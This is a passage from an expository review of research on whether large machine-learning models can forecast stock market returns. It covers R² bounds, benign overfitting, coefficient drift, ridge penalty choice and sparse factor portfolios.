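Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, take the argument about limits further and claim that a negative R² can hide a strong signal. Noise in the training returns makes the fitted forecasts vary. Let L be the variance this adds, divided by the noise variance. An analyst can calculate L from the regressors alone. If there were nothing to predict, the out-of-sample R² would be about −L, so a less negative value is evidence of a signal. In large samples,

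true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L)/(1 + L).

For example, if the out-of-sample R² is −10% and L is 0.375, the true R² is at least 20%. Chen and colleagues report the same lower bound for US market returns, although the best existing models achieve an R² of only 1% to 2% for monthly returns. They found a lower bound of 10% for the part of the Treasury bill rate that its previous value does not explain, and a nonlinear model did reach an out-of-sample R² of 10%.

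The bound for market returns is harder to check because no model comes near it. It also assumes that the noise has the same variance every month and is independent of the predictors, but stock returns vary more in turbulent periods than in calm ones.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if none of the features has any effect, the best penalty is infinite and the best ridge forecast is the historical average. They also measure complexity by effective degrees of freedom, so a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion counts as having one parameter, its intercept.

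Their theory also explains why falling error need not mean learning. The table applies the earlier formula for unpenalised fits to uncorrelated features with σ² = 1:

| Features per observation | Excess error, no signal | Excess error, SNR of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.025 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0.050 |

Adding features reduces the error in both columns, almost entirely because the forecasts shrink toward zero. The error never falls below that of always predicting zero.

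Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in market returns with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. When the model included an intercept, a very heavy penalty gave a lower error than the unpenalised fit at every number of features, and its forecasts were almost identical to the historical average. Similarly, Elmore and Strauss (2025) report that with 12-month windows, forecasts under a large penalty had a correlation of 97.5% with the average return over the past year.

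The original model has no intercept, but Guo and colleagues argue that it recovers the historical average indirectly, because its features do not have a mean of zero. When they centred the features, the forecasting power disappeared. Models with the real predictors also did not significantly outperform models with randomly resampled ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that the standard predictors have no true forecasting power. That conclusion is too strong if the signal is weak rather than absent, because ridge with an infinite penalty is then only slightly worse than the best ridge fit, and their tests could easily miss the difference.

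### When the coefficients drift

Even a real signal is of little use if it changes before the forecast. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, work out the cost for unpenalised regression with uncorrelated features. Let β be the coefficients in the training data and β₀ those in the new data. If the analyst observes all the relevant regressors, the excess error is

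σ²γ/(1 − γ) + ‖β₀ − β‖² when γ < 1, and

σ²/(γ − 1) + ‖β₀ − β‖²/γ + (1 − 1/γ)‖β₀‖² when γ > 1.

When there are fewer features than observations, the drift term ‖β₀ − β‖² adds its full value to the error. When there are more, the term is multiplied by 1/γ, where γ is the number of features per observation, because the fit retains only that share of the old coefficients on average. With 1,000 features per observation, drift adds almost nothing to the error, but the forecast also captures almost none of the signal.

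Comparing the second formula with the zero predictor's error, ‖β₀‖², shows how strong a signal the unpenalised fit needs. It beats zero only if

2β·β₀ − ‖β‖² > σ²γ/(γ − 1).

Without drift, this is the earlier requirement of an SNR above one. If every effect fades by a quarter, the SNR must be above two, and if every effect halves, no SNR is high enough. The SNR of monthly stock returns is far below these values. Strongly correlated features, like those in the market study, can make the task easier than these formulas imply.

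Coqueret and Laguerre also reran the market strategy over 15-year periods. Its average return was about 0.5% a month in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019, compared with 4% over the full sample. The contrast between periods is more informative than the levels, which depend on the size of the positions. The strong recent returns seem to conflict with Nagel's finding that the gains came early, but Nagel's figures exclude the return from market exposure, which may explain part of the difference.

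The results also varied with the *bandwidth*, the number that multiplies the random weights inside the sine and cosine, which Kelly and colleagues set to 2. A larger bandwidth gave more consistent returns, but their average fell toward zero. This may be because, in Nagel's similarity formula, a larger bandwidth makes all past months less similar to the present one, which shrinks every forecast.

### A penalty that allows for a weaker signal

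*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) examines which penalties let ridge regression with random features beat a forecast of zero. If the penalty is below a certain threshold, ridge cannot beat zero at any signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Each penalty above the threshold has a minimum SNR at which ridge can beat zero, which Laguerre calls the SNR frontier. Drift in the coefficients always raises this minimum.

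A simple version follows from the earlier approximation for weak signals and uncorrelated features. Ridge beats zero if the penalty is above roughly

γ/(2k·SNR),

where k is the share of the old effects that survives. If k falls from 1 to 0.5, the minimum penalty doubles. An analyst who fears that the signal will weaken can therefore set the penalty for the weaker signal in advance.

Laguerre applies the same idea to US market returns by estimating the average SNR and choosing a penalty high enough to allow for a fall in it. The resulting portfolios were worth substantially more to an investor than a short-term reversal strategy. In theory, however, ridge never beats a forecast of zero at any penalty if the signal is spread evenly over all the patterns the features can represent, including those they represent only faintly. This is a harder case than the isotropic signals of earlier sections,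 where the coefficients on the regressors have equal expected size.

### Many candidates, few active factors

The large models in this dispute spread small weights over all their features. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, test an alternative on a different task, choosing a portfolio of many individual stocks. They create up to 432 million candidate factors, each the return on a portfolio that weights stocks by a random feature of their characteristics. Their method, *basis pursuit*, also fits the training data exactly, but it picks the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients rather than the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With 180 months of data, it needs nonzero weights on at most 180 factors.

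The dense model had the higher Sharpe ratio with fewer candidates, but the sparse model was slightly ahead with all 432 million, at 3.59 against 3.53. This lead appeared only far beyond 1,000 candidates per observation, the limit of the earlier study of dense models. The result shows that a model does not need to use every candidate, even when the set is very large. It does not contradict the finding that ridge beats the lasso when signals are weak, because Sharpe ratios above three indicate a much stronger signal than the one in monthly market returns.

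### What would settle it

The evidence on the 12-month strategy favours Nagel. Its forecasts are close to a shrunken average of recent returns, and they survive the removal of most of the information in the predictors. It is still unclear whether a large model with a longer window and a much heavier penalty can forecast the market. In Shen and Xiu's comparison, ridge had an out-of-sample R² of 0.80% for annual market returns.

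New data will not settle this soon, because an information ratio of 0.255 a year takes about 60 years to produce a t-statistic of two. Testing in other markets is faster, and Kelly reports that larger models also did better in foreign shares, bonds and futures. But a mechanical momentum rule would have succeeded in any of those markets where momentum was profitable, so these tests must also be run with scrambled predictors to tell the two explanations apart.
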